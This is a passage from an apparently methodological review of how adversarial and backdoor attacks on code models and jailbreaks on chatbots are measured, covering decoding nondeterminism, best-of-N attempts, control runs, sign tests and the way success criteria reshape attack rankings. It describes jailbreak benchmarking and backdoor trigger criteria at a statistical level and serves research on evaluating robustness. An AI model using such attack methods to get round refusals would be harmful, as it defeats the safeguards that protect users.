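Greedy decoding corresponds to a temperature of 0. Yang says the ReCode study used it "to eliminate randomness effect". *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) still describes output at temperature 0 as deterministic.

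Code models often give different outputs for the same prompt, even at temperature 0. Ouyang and colleagues generated five programs for each HumanEval problem at that setting, and for 18.29% of the problems, they found no test on which all five agreed.

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) traces the variation to rounding. Computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on the type and number of processors and on how many requests the system handles together (the batch size). In one example, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. Under a different setup, "have" was slightly more likely, at 46.65% to 46.64%. Once one word differs, the rest of the output can differ too.

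Yuan and colleagues ran four models with 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. In a common 16-bit number format, the standard deviation of accuracy on easy LiveCodeBench problems ranged from 0.79 to 2.31 percentage points. In a more precise 32-bit format, it was at most 0.37 points.

Researchers who use a hosted model can't control any of this. Willison (2025) quotes an analysis from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, which found that server load is the main cause of the variation in output. The batch size changes with the number of requests from other users, so the same prompt can give different output at a busy time.

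The effect on correctness varies widely:

- In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 6 to 11 different programs per experiment at temperature 0, and all of them were correct.
- In *Sharing State Between Prompts and Programs* (2025), the pass rates of GPT-4.1 at temperature 0 had standard deviations of 1 to 4 percentage points over five runs.
- *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites experiments in which accuracy changed by double-digit percentages between repeated runs at temperature 0.

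A stable average can also hide changes in individual results. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) used GPT-5, which doesn't let users set the temperature, to write test cases for 43 requirements three times. The success rate stayed close to 96%, but the number of valid test cases changed for 10 of the requirements. An attack success rate counts individual results, so a steady average doesn't rule out chance.

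Even if the model's output were perfectly repeatable, two candidate words could be almost equally likely, and then nearly any edit to the prompt, even an extra blank line, could change which one the model picks. The original prompt might then pass every time and the changed prompt fail every time. That is a weakness in the model, but it's poor evidence that the attack found an especially harmful change.

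### How extra attempts raise the success rate

If each of an attack's attempts succeeds independently with probability $q$, the probability of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

$$1 - (1 - q)^K.$$

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an attack whose attempts each succeed 1% of the time. With 90 attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 60%. With 500 attempts, the number that Du and colleagues allowed StyleTransfer, it would be 99.3%.

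Real attempts are not independent, and some examples are much easier to break than others. StyleTransfer succeeded on at most 30% of the programs for any model, so for most programs, a single rewrite must have had far less than a 1% chance of success. The random renaming attack MHM succeeded on about 90% of programs, and luck with harmless rewrites probably isn't enough to explain that.

Many searches, including Strike's, stop at the first success. That success is reproducible if the model always gives the same output for the same input, but if the output varies, it may be due to chance. Suppose a model passes 98% of the time whatever the prompt, and the attacker can try up to 50 variants per problem. The attack will "succeed" on $1 - 0.98^{50}$, or about 64%, of the problems, but only about 2% of the successful prompts will fail the model again when the researcher reruns them.

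Early stopping also makes the average number of queries a poor measure of how many attempts an attack was allowed. MHM could try 30 names in each of 100 rounds, but it averaged only 395 queries per program on CodeBERT's summaries because most searches ended early. Unsuccessful searches tend to use all the queries they are allowed. Du and colleagues found that attacks with more queries generally succeeded more often, but ALERT averaged the most queries across all tasks (1,946) and had only the fourth-highest success rate of the five attacks. Success rates at several fixed limits, such as 1, 10 and 100 attempts, would be easier to interpret.

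Research on jailbreaks, which try to make a chatbot answer requests it should refuse, suggests how much the number of attempts can affect an attack's measured success rate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published comparison between attacks with success rates of 89% and 31%. The 89% came from picking the best of 392 responses to each request, and the 31% came from a single response to each.

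Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unchanged requests to Llama 2, 50 times each and at a high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. An earlier study reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreaks, with about 50 attempts, and 31% for the unchanged requests, with one attempt. The two studies used different judges, so the 83% and 88% aren't strictly comparable. Still, much of the jailbreak's apparent advantage may come from the extra attempts.

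The number of attempts may change which attack looks better. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments on the model Vicuna, an attack that rewrites the request beat another attack, DeepInception, by 32 percentage points, but it could use up to 25 responses per request while DeepInception could use only one. When both could use five, the rewriting attack trailed by 50 points. The researchers also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the response limit may not account for the whole reversal.

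*Back in Black* (2021), which compares attacks on image classifiers, warns against comparing published success rates directly. Two papers reported rates of 92.2% and 100% against the same classifier. To rank the attacks, a researcher would need to know that both had the same query limit and the same limit on how far they could change an image.

### Control runs

The simplest control is to test the original prompt as if it were an attack. The researcher uses one set of runs to decide which examples are eligible, then gives the original prompt as many fresh attempts as the attack and applies the same success criterion to both. If the attack succeeds on 40% of the eligible examples and the original prompt meets the criterion on 25%, the attack adds 15 percentage points.

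These must be separate requests, because asking once for several programs can hide most of the variation. Ouyang and colleagues tested both methods on CodeContests problems at temperature 0, generating five programs each way. Programs from a single request gave the same output on essentially every test, while all five programs from separate requests agreed on only 37% of the tests.

Stricter eligibility can also reduce the effect of chance. *Guidelines to Prompt Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2026), a study of how to improve prompts, generated ten programs per task and kept only the tasks on which all ten failed. An attack study could instead keep only the tasks on which all ten pass. A task that the model solves 80% of the time would then be eligible only 11% of the time ($0.8^{10}$). However, the results would mostly describe tasks that are easy for the model, and an attack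 might do more damage on harder ones.

Repeated runs are less useful for a model that nearly always gives the same output for the same input, because the no-attack rate will be close to 0%. A better control is to make random harmless changes, such as adding blank lines or neutral comments. The control needs to try as many changes as the attack is allowed to try. If the random changes cause almost as many failures as the attack does, the model is fragile but the attack's search adds little.

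In *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering*, Weiss, Hecking-Harbusch and colleagues (2025) used unchanged code as a control when testing a system that translates C programs into Rust. They ran the system 20 times on each of 50 unchanged files, then tried 51 kinds of change that preserve the code's behavior. With GPT-4o mini, most changes gave about the same pass@5 as the unchanged code. One exception, moving blocks of code into new functions, clearly lowered the success rate.

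They also drew random sets of 20 changes and compared the worst, average and best result for each file. The average was almost the same as for unchanged code, but the worst and best were far apart. Part of that gap would appear without any changes, because the worst of 20 results is normally below the average. A matching control would take the worst of 20 results from unchanged code, each based on the same number of runs.

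When an attack stops at its first success, researchers also need to confirm the result on fresh samples. They run each successful prompt and the original several more times and count only the new results. In the earlier example with 50 variants, this would show that nearly all of the 64% was luck.

### Paired tests and intervals

A difference between an attack and its control can also be due to chance. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates two sources of error. Prediction noise comes from a model giving different answers to the same question, and data noise comes from which questions the benchmark happens to include. Running the model more times on the same questions reduces only the prediction noise.

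Both can be large on a benchmark the size of HumanEval, which has 164 problems. Wang estimates how far apart two models with pass rates near 50% must be for the difference to be statistically significant:

| Comparison | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|
| Overall pass rates, one run per problem | 11 points |
| Results paired by problem, one run each | 8 points |
| Results paired by problem, averaged over many runs | 2 to 4 points |

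Pairing two models' results helps because many of the same problems are hard for both. A researcher can likewise pair one model's results on the original prompts with its results on the changed prompts.

A sign test is a simple option for pass-fail results. If a change has no effect, a problem with pass rate $p$ is as likely to go from pass to fail as from fail to pass, since both have probability $p(1-p)$. In the Copilot study, 14 methods went from pass to fail and 24 from fail to pass. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would happen about 14% of the time. The 95% interval for the change in the pass rate is roughly −0.2 to +2.5 percentage points, so the results don't clearly show that the paraphrases helped or hurt.

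An attack success rate needs a different comparison, because it counts only losses and is above 0 even if they are all due to chance. Suppose an attack and a control each get five attempts on the same 100 eligible problems:

| | Control breaks the problem | Control doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack breaks the problem** | 20 | 20 |
| **Attack doesn't** | 5 | 55 |

The attack's success rate is 40% and the control's is 25%. The sign test uses only the 25 problems on which they differ, of which the attack alone succeeds on 20 and the control alone on 5. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 0.4% of the time, so the attack almost certainly has some effect. The 95% interval for its advantage is wide, from about 6 to 24 percentage points.

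Duan and colleagues ran each attack three times and compared attacks with a paired permutation test, which randomly swaps two attacks' results on individual programs and checks how often the resulting difference is at least as large as the observed one. After correcting for the number of tests, they found that Strike beat the strongest applicable rival in all nine combinations of task and model. This is good evidence that Strike succeeds more often than the other attacks as configured, but each rival ran with its own recommended settings, so the attacks did not necessarily have equal numbers of attempts.

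Statistical tests can't correct a biased success criterion. If a judge recognizes a true success with probability TPR and wrongly reports one with probability FPR, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected success rate is

$$\text{TPR} \cdot \alpha + \text{FPR} \cdot (1 - \alpha),$$

where $\alpha$ is the true rate. In their example, two systems have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The judge misses more successes on one system and reports more false ones on the other, so the measured rates are 46% and 60%. More examples would make that difference look more certain, although the two systems are equally vulnerable.

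## How much do published results depend on the criterion?

In that example, the judge's mistakes shifted the success rate by up to 10 percentage points. Switching to another success criterion can shift it much further. Suppose an attack on a summarizer changes four BLEU scores like this:

| Program | Clean score | Attacked score | Points lost | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 30 | 30 | 50% |
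| B | 12 | 0 | 12 | 100% |
| C | 20 | 15 | 5 | 25% |
| D | 40 | 38 | 2 | 5% |

A researcher could report any of these results for the attack:

| Measure | Result | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Any drop | 100% | A, B, C, D |
| Drop of at least 5 points | 75% | A, B, C |
| Loss of at least half the score | 50% | A, B |
| Drop of at least 20 points | 25% | A |
| BLEU of 0 | 25% | B |
| Average of the relative losses | 45% | – |
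| Relative loss of the average score | 37% | – |

Two rules can give the same success rate with no successes in common. Only program A loses 20 points and only program B falls to 0, so both rules give a rate of 25%. The last two rows differ because averaging the relative losses gives each program equal weight, while the average score (33 before the attack and 20.75 after) depends more on programs with high scores.

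The criterion can also change which of two attacks looks stronger. If another attack lowered the same four scores to 29, 5, 9 and 19, every program would lose more than half its score but none would fall to 0. If success means losing at least half the score, this attack's success rate would be 100%, compared with 50% for the first attack. If success means a BLEU of 0, its rate would be 0%, compared with 25% for the first.

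### Average damage and success in the CodeAttack results

Published results contain the same kind of reversal. Jha and Reddy compared CodeAttack with two attacks designed for ordinary text, TextFooler, which swaps words for synonyms, and BERT-Attack, which gets its replacements from a language model. They report each attack's average drop in BLEU or CodeBLEU and the share of its attempts that reached a threshold φ, whose value they did not publish. In 7 of the 18 combinations of task and victim model, one attack caused a larger average drop than another but had a lower success rate. The table shows four of these cases.

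| Task and victim model | Attack | Average drop (points) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHP summaries, CodeBERT | TextFooler | 5.37 | 61.10% |
| | BERT-Attack | 8.35 | 56.47% |
| Java summaries, RoBERTa | TextFooler | 3.24 | 44.90% |
| | BERT-Attack | 4.58 | 42.59% |
| Java repair, CodeT5 | BERT-Attack | 8.43 | 94.33% |
| | CodeAttack | 7.92 | 99.36% |
| C#-to-Java translation, GraphCodeBERT | BERT-Attack | 30.26 | 94.33% |
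| | CodeAttack | 27.99 | 98.00% |

On the PHP summaries, BERT-Attack succeeded less often than TextFooler but probably did more damage each time it succeeded. If failed attacks left the score unchanged, a successful BERT-Attack lowered it by 14.8 points on average (8.35 / 0.5647) and a successful TextFooler attack by 8.8. BERT-Attack also changed 15.8 tokens per program, compared with 2.9 for TextFooler. A success rate doesn't measure damage beyond the threshold, so the better attack depends on whether the attacker wants to degrade more summaries or degrade fewer of them more severely.

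The kind of damage can also differ a lot. In one of Jha and Reddy's Java examples, the clean summary was "Makes sure the fast-path emits in order". After TextFooler's changes, the summary described a method "used to avoid the need for the fast path to emit a value", which misses the main point but is on topic. After BERT-Attack the summary was "period 0", and after CodeAttack it was "dddddsssss". None of these outputs shares a four-word sequence with the clean summary, so all three would score 0 without smoothing if the clean summary were the reference.

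The results also put a tighter limit on the threshold φ. CodeAttack's average drop on CodeBERT's Java summaries had limited it to about 4 points. TextFooler succeeded on 42.4% of the same summaries with an average drop of only 1.21 points. If all three attacks used the same threshold and failed attacks did not raise scores on average, φ was at most 2.9 points (1.21 / 0.424).

A stricter rule could have given much lower success rates. Suppose all programs had the same clean score and no attack raised a score. The share of programs that fell to 0 then can't be higher than the average relative loss, and the share that lost at least half can't be more than twice that loss. For CodeAttack, this gives the following limits:

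| Task and victim model | Average score | Reported success | Lost at least half | Fell to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java repair, CodeT5 | 61.13 → 53.21 | 99.36% | At most 26% | At most 13% |
| Java summaries, CodeBERT | 17.65 → 14.69 | 73.70% | At most 34% | At most 17% |
| PHP summaries, CodeBERT | 19.76 → 10.88 | 88.32% | At most 90% | At most 45% |

Real clean scores vary, so the true shares could be somewhat higher if the attack mostly hit programs with low scores. Even so, the 99.36% doesn't mean that the attack ruined nearly all repairs. The small drop in CodeBLEU doesn't show that the repairs survived either, because undoing a fix may change only a few tokens.

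Jha and Reddy conclude that translation is easier to attack than repair or summarization, but that depends on the measure. The table gives averages over three victim models per task, again for CodeAttack.

| Task | Points lost | Relative degradation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| C#-to-Java translation (CodeBLEU) | **19.1** | 27.5% | 95.0% |
| Java repair (CodeBLEU) | 9.1 | 14.8% | **99.4%** |
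| PHP summarization (BLEU) | 8.7 | **44.1%** | 86.2% |

(For CodeT5's PHP summaries, the paper prints drops about 0.6 points larger than the difference between its own scores. The table uses the scores.)

A different task is the most vulnerable in each column. No column is enough to determine which task is most vulnerable overall, because CodeBLEU points and BLEU points measure different things, and one of the three summarizers is a model not used for the other tasks.

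The success rates would also fall if the changed code had to be valid. Three people checked samples of CodeAttack's output and found correct syntax in 70% of the C# programs, 60% of the Java programs and 76% of the Python programs. If 60% also holds for the successful attacks on CodeBERT's Java summaries, the success rate there would fall from 73.70% to about 44%.

### The same attack under three text scores

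Zhou and colleagues scored their ACCENT attack with METEOR and ROUGE-L as well as BLEU. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even if other words come in between. The table shows each summarizer's relative loss on Python after up to two renamings.

| Summarizer | BLEU | METEOR | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 40.6% | 49.5% | 34.8% |
| Transformer | 43.1% | 52.6% | **37.3%** |
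| GNN | 38.0% | 53.3% | 37.1% |
| CSCG | **61.4%** | **64.7%** | 31.6% |
| Rencos | 7.0% | 15.4% | 10.4% |

CSCG is by far the most fragile model when measured by BLEU, and Zhou and colleagues call its output after the attack almost meaningless. But its ROUGE-L score fell less than that of any other model except Rencos. Its attacked summaries may still have contained many of the right words in the right order, with enough changes between them to break up the four-word sequences.

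In their study, the choice of score mattered less for ranking attacks than for ranking models. They also ran an adapted version of MHM, and with up to two renamings, the more damaging attack was the same under all three scores for each of the ten combinations of model and programming language. ACCENT did more damage in nine of the ten. However, all three scores measure word overlap, and judging by meaning might give a different ranking.

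### When the changed code has to look natural

An attacker may also need code that a programmer wouldn't find suspicious. Mu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluate-and-Purify*, ran four renaming attacks and had GPT-4 rate how natural the successful examples looked, on a scale from 1 to 5. They suggest treating a score of 2 or less as a sign of an attack. Multiplying each success rate by the share of successful examples that scored 3 or more gives a success rate for attacks that also have to look natural. These are the results for CodeBERT's summaries:

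| Attack | Success rate | Successes rated 3 or more | Success with natural code |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHM | 90.55% | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| WIR-Random | 70.54% | 1.7% | 1.2% |
| BeamAttack | 44.69% | 42.7% | 19.1% |
| ALERT | 39.43% | 23.9% | 9.4% |

Adding this requirement takes MHM from first place to joint last. The last column may understate what the attacks could do, because a search that stops at its first success might have found a more natural version if it had continued. GPT-4's ratings are also imperfect. On the summarization examples, they matched human ratings exactly 63% of the time and came within one point 94% of the time. A smaller model that Mu and colleagues trained to imitate GPT-4 rated 9.5% of unaltered programs 2 or lower.

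### Are summarizers easier to attack than classifiers?

Du and colleagues concluded that code models are less robust on generation than on classification. The average success rate over five attacks and three models was 52.25% for summarization, 24.39% for clone detection and 22.62% for vulnerability detection.

These rates don't measure the same kind of failure, since a harmless rewording can count as a successful attack only for summaries. The models also performed very differently before the attacks. The vulnerability detectors were at least 97% accurate, but the summarizers' average BLEU-4 on clean inputs was below 19. Many summaries therefore probably had little overlap with the reference summaries for an attack to reduce.

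Much of the gap comes from method names. The table shows how often MHM succeeded against CodeBERT when it could replace up to three names in one part of the program.

| Names replaced | Clone detection | Vulnerability detection | Summarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method name and parameters | 17.90% | 19.81% | 88.81% |
| In `if` statements | 23.37% | 21.07% | 32.40% |
| In `for` statements | 26.05% | 18.40% | 35.14% |
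| In `return` statements | 11.26% | 10.60% | 29.77% |

Summarization still has the highest rate in every row, but its lead shrinks from about 70 percentage points to between 9 and 19. A method's name is less useful to a classifier than to a summarizer. StyleTransfer, which doesn't change existing names, succeeded about as often on summarization (17.0% on average) as on vulnerability prediction (18.9%). It succeeded far less often on clone detection, at 0.5%.

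The order of the tasks also reverses in the study by Duan and colleagues, who used different vulnerability data. Here are both studies' results for ALERT against CodeGPT:

| Study | Clean accuracy on vulnerabilities | Success on vulnerabilities | Success on summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | 97.45% | 4.75% | 23.50% |
| Duan and colleagues | 65.23% | 62.46% | 39.91% |

A likely reason is that a model with 65% accuracy on a two-way choice often gives both answers similar probabilities, so a small change can flip its answer. Duan and colleagues' attack, Strike, also succeeded more often on vulnerability detection than on summarization for all three models. CodeBERT under ALERT is an exception, with success rates of 50.49% on vulnerability detection and 62.50% on summarization.

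The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than Du and colleagues make. Renaming a method often removes the overlap between its generated summary and the reference. But whether summarizers are less robust than classifiers depends on the success rule, the type of edit and how well the classifier performed before the attack.

Summarizers can look very robust under a different measure. *An Empirical Study on Capability of Large Language Models in Understanding Code Semantics* (2024) compared models' summaries before and after meaning-preserving edits and found an average semantic similarity of about 0.9. However, edits that changed what the code does also altered the summaries by only about 0.1. Either the models missed these changes in behavior or the similarity score didn't reflect them, so a score of 0.9 is poor evidence of robustness.

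### Different results under the same rule

Using the same criterion doesn't make results comparable either. Under the zero rule, Du and colleagues report a 48.58% success rate for ALERT against CodeBERT's summaries, while Duan and colleagues report 62.50%. Mu and colleagues report 39.43%. They don't state their rule for summaries, but they probably used the zero rule too, since they repeat Du and colleagues' attacks on the same dataset and the attacked summary in their worked example has a BLEU-4 of 0.

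The ranking of ALERT and BeamAttack changes as well:

| Study | Victim model | ALERT | BeamAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | CodeBERT | 48.58% | **51.46%** |
| | PLBART | 54.37% | **58.29%** |
| Mu and colleagues | CodeBERT | 39.43% | **44.69%** |
| | CodeGPT | 31.28% | **32.91%** |
| | PLBART | 59.43% | **65.34%** |
| Duan and colleagues | CodeGPT | **39.91%** | 29.37% |
| | Average of CodeBERT, CodeGPT and CodeT5 | **48.44%** | 37.26% |

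BeamAttack leads by 2 to 6 points in the two earlier studies and trails by 11 on average in the newest one. Du and colleagues developed BeamAttack themselves, but Mu and colleagues did not, so bias toward one's own method can't be the whole explanation. Several differences in setup could matter:

- Duan and colleagues exclude summaries that already scored 0, while Du and colleagues don't explain which summaries they skipped. Including summaries that started at 0 would have raised Du and colleagues' rate, so this can't be why it is lower.
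- CodeGPT's clean BLEU-4 was 15.36 for Du and colleagues and 19.68 for Duan and colleagues. CodeBERT's was 18.75 in both studies, so a difference in the victim model probably doesn't account for the 14-point gap on CodeBERT.
- Yang and colleagues tested ALERT on three classification tasks, so anyone who uses it on summaries has to adapt it. Du and colleagues describe a search guided by the probability of the correct output, whereas Duan and colleagues assume that an attacker sees only the generated text. ALERT may have followed different signals in the two studies.
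- BeamAttack's released code needs a dataset with each program's names already sorted by type of statement. Duan and colleagues couldn't run it on their vulnerability data for this reason. Any mismatch in the sorted names for the summarization data would have weakened BeamAttack but not ALERT.
- The studies may have computed BLEU differently. *Can Large Language Models Serve as Evaluators for Code Summarization?* (2024) lists two versions used for code summaries that come from the same NLTK library and differ only in the smoothing method. Switching smoothing on would probably change these rates by far more than 14 points, but smaller differences, such as how the software splits punctuation, could have a moderate effect.
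- Du and colleagues attacked only a sample of the test set, but with 4,000 programs, sampling error is only about 1.5 percentage points in either direction.

The adaptation of ALERT seems the most likely cause of the gap on CodeBERT, but only rerunning both versions on the same programs could confirm it. Results can also differ between studies when success doesn't depend on BLEU. In vulnerability detection, an attack succeeds if it flips the model's label. On the OWASP benchmark, MHM's success rate against CodeBERT was 57.12% in Du and colleagues' study and 41.94% in Mu and colleagues' study. Comparing attacks is therefore much safer within one study than across two, even if both use the same success criterion.

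### Criteria by study

Some studies of the same task differ in both the attack's goal and the rule for counting success. On code repair, *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (2026) counts only outputs that exactly match the attacker's chosen patch, whereas CodeAttack, which reported a 99.36% success rate, required only a fall in CodeBLEU.

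The table lists the main criteria for generated names, summaries and programs.

| Study | Output | What counts as success | What the reported figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yefet and colleagues | Method name | The name changes, or becomes the target name | Share of methods named correctly before the attack |
| Srikant and colleagues | Method name | A correct sub-word becomes wrong | Share of correct sub-words lost |
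| Zhou and colleagues | Summary | No rule for single examples | Relative loss of BLEU times the share of programs that compile |
| Jha and Reddy | Summary, translated code or repaired code | BLEU or CodeBLEU falls by at least φ, which has no published value | Share of successful attacks |
| Du and colleagues | Summary | BLEU of 0 | Share of attacked programs, with unclear eligibility |
| Mu and colleagues | Summary | Not stated, but probably a BLEU of 0 | Share of successful attacks |
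| Duan and colleagues | Summary | BLEU-4 of 0 (Strike must also pass static checks) | Share of programs with a clean BLEU-4 above 0 |
| Zhou, Huang and colleagues | Translated code, among others | BLEU or CodeBLEU falls by half | Share of the changed programs that the attack generated |
| Yang, Xu and colleagues | Summary or method name | Output equals the attacker's target | Share of inputs with a trigger |
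| *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* | Repaired code | Output equals the target patch | Share of inputs with a trigger, sampled from 15% of the test set |
| Wang and colleagues (ReCode) | Program | Failed tests for any changed prompt | Relative fall in problems solved, and share of problems that flip |
| Liu and colleagues (2025) | Program | Same as ReCode | Share of problems solved under attack, and its relative fall |
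| Rabbi and colleagues | Program | Failed tests for any of five changed prompts, or for at least three | Same as ReCode, under both rules |
| Liu and colleagues (2026) | Program | No rule for single problems | Relative fall in average pass@1 |
| Tessa and colleagues | Program | Insecure code, whether or not it works | Shares of outputs that are secure, that work, and that do both |
| Del Orbe and colleagues | Program | Vulnerable code, with no test of function | Share of vulnerable outputs, averaged over models |
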